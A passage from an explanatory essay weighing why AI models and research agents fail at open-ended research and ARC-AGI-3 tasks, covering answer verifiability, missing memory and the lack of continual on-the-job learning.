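One explanation is that models do best where software can check their answers, because reinforcement learning can then reward good attempts without human judges. This fits the contrast between proving a theorem and writing a good research paper. Marcus expected Astra to perform best in fields with verifiable answers.

But InnovationEval had a clear numerical score, and the models still failed. The computing time and reliability of a check may matter more than whether an answer can be checked at all. Lean can reject a faulty proof in seconds or minutes, and its result is always the same. Testing a training method takes many GPU-hours, and the score varies by chance from run to run. Astra's weakness in software engineering also suggests that checkable answers are not enough, since programs are among the easiest things to test automatically.

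AI reviewers might extend this kind of training to research. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used for self-review correctly rejected every draft, but none of the drafts was good, so they might have rejected a good paper too.

Missing memory is the best explanation for the early ARC-AGI-3 scores, because restoring it raised them so much, but it can't explain every failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long records. The agent still failed in much the same ways.

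The remaining explanation is Sutton's point that models don't keep learning on the job, so they have to rely on notes. Notes are enough for a simple game: Frieder's agents wrote down confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. But it is harder to write down how to sense which results a colleague will find convincing.

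The research agents' response to criticism fits this explanation, since repeated negative reviews changed their wording but not their plans. Poor judgement could equally explain their response, and Kirgis's co-authors disagree about which it was. A direct test would have the same agent do one job for several months and measure whether it made fewer mistakes as it went on. None of these studies lasted long enough to test this.
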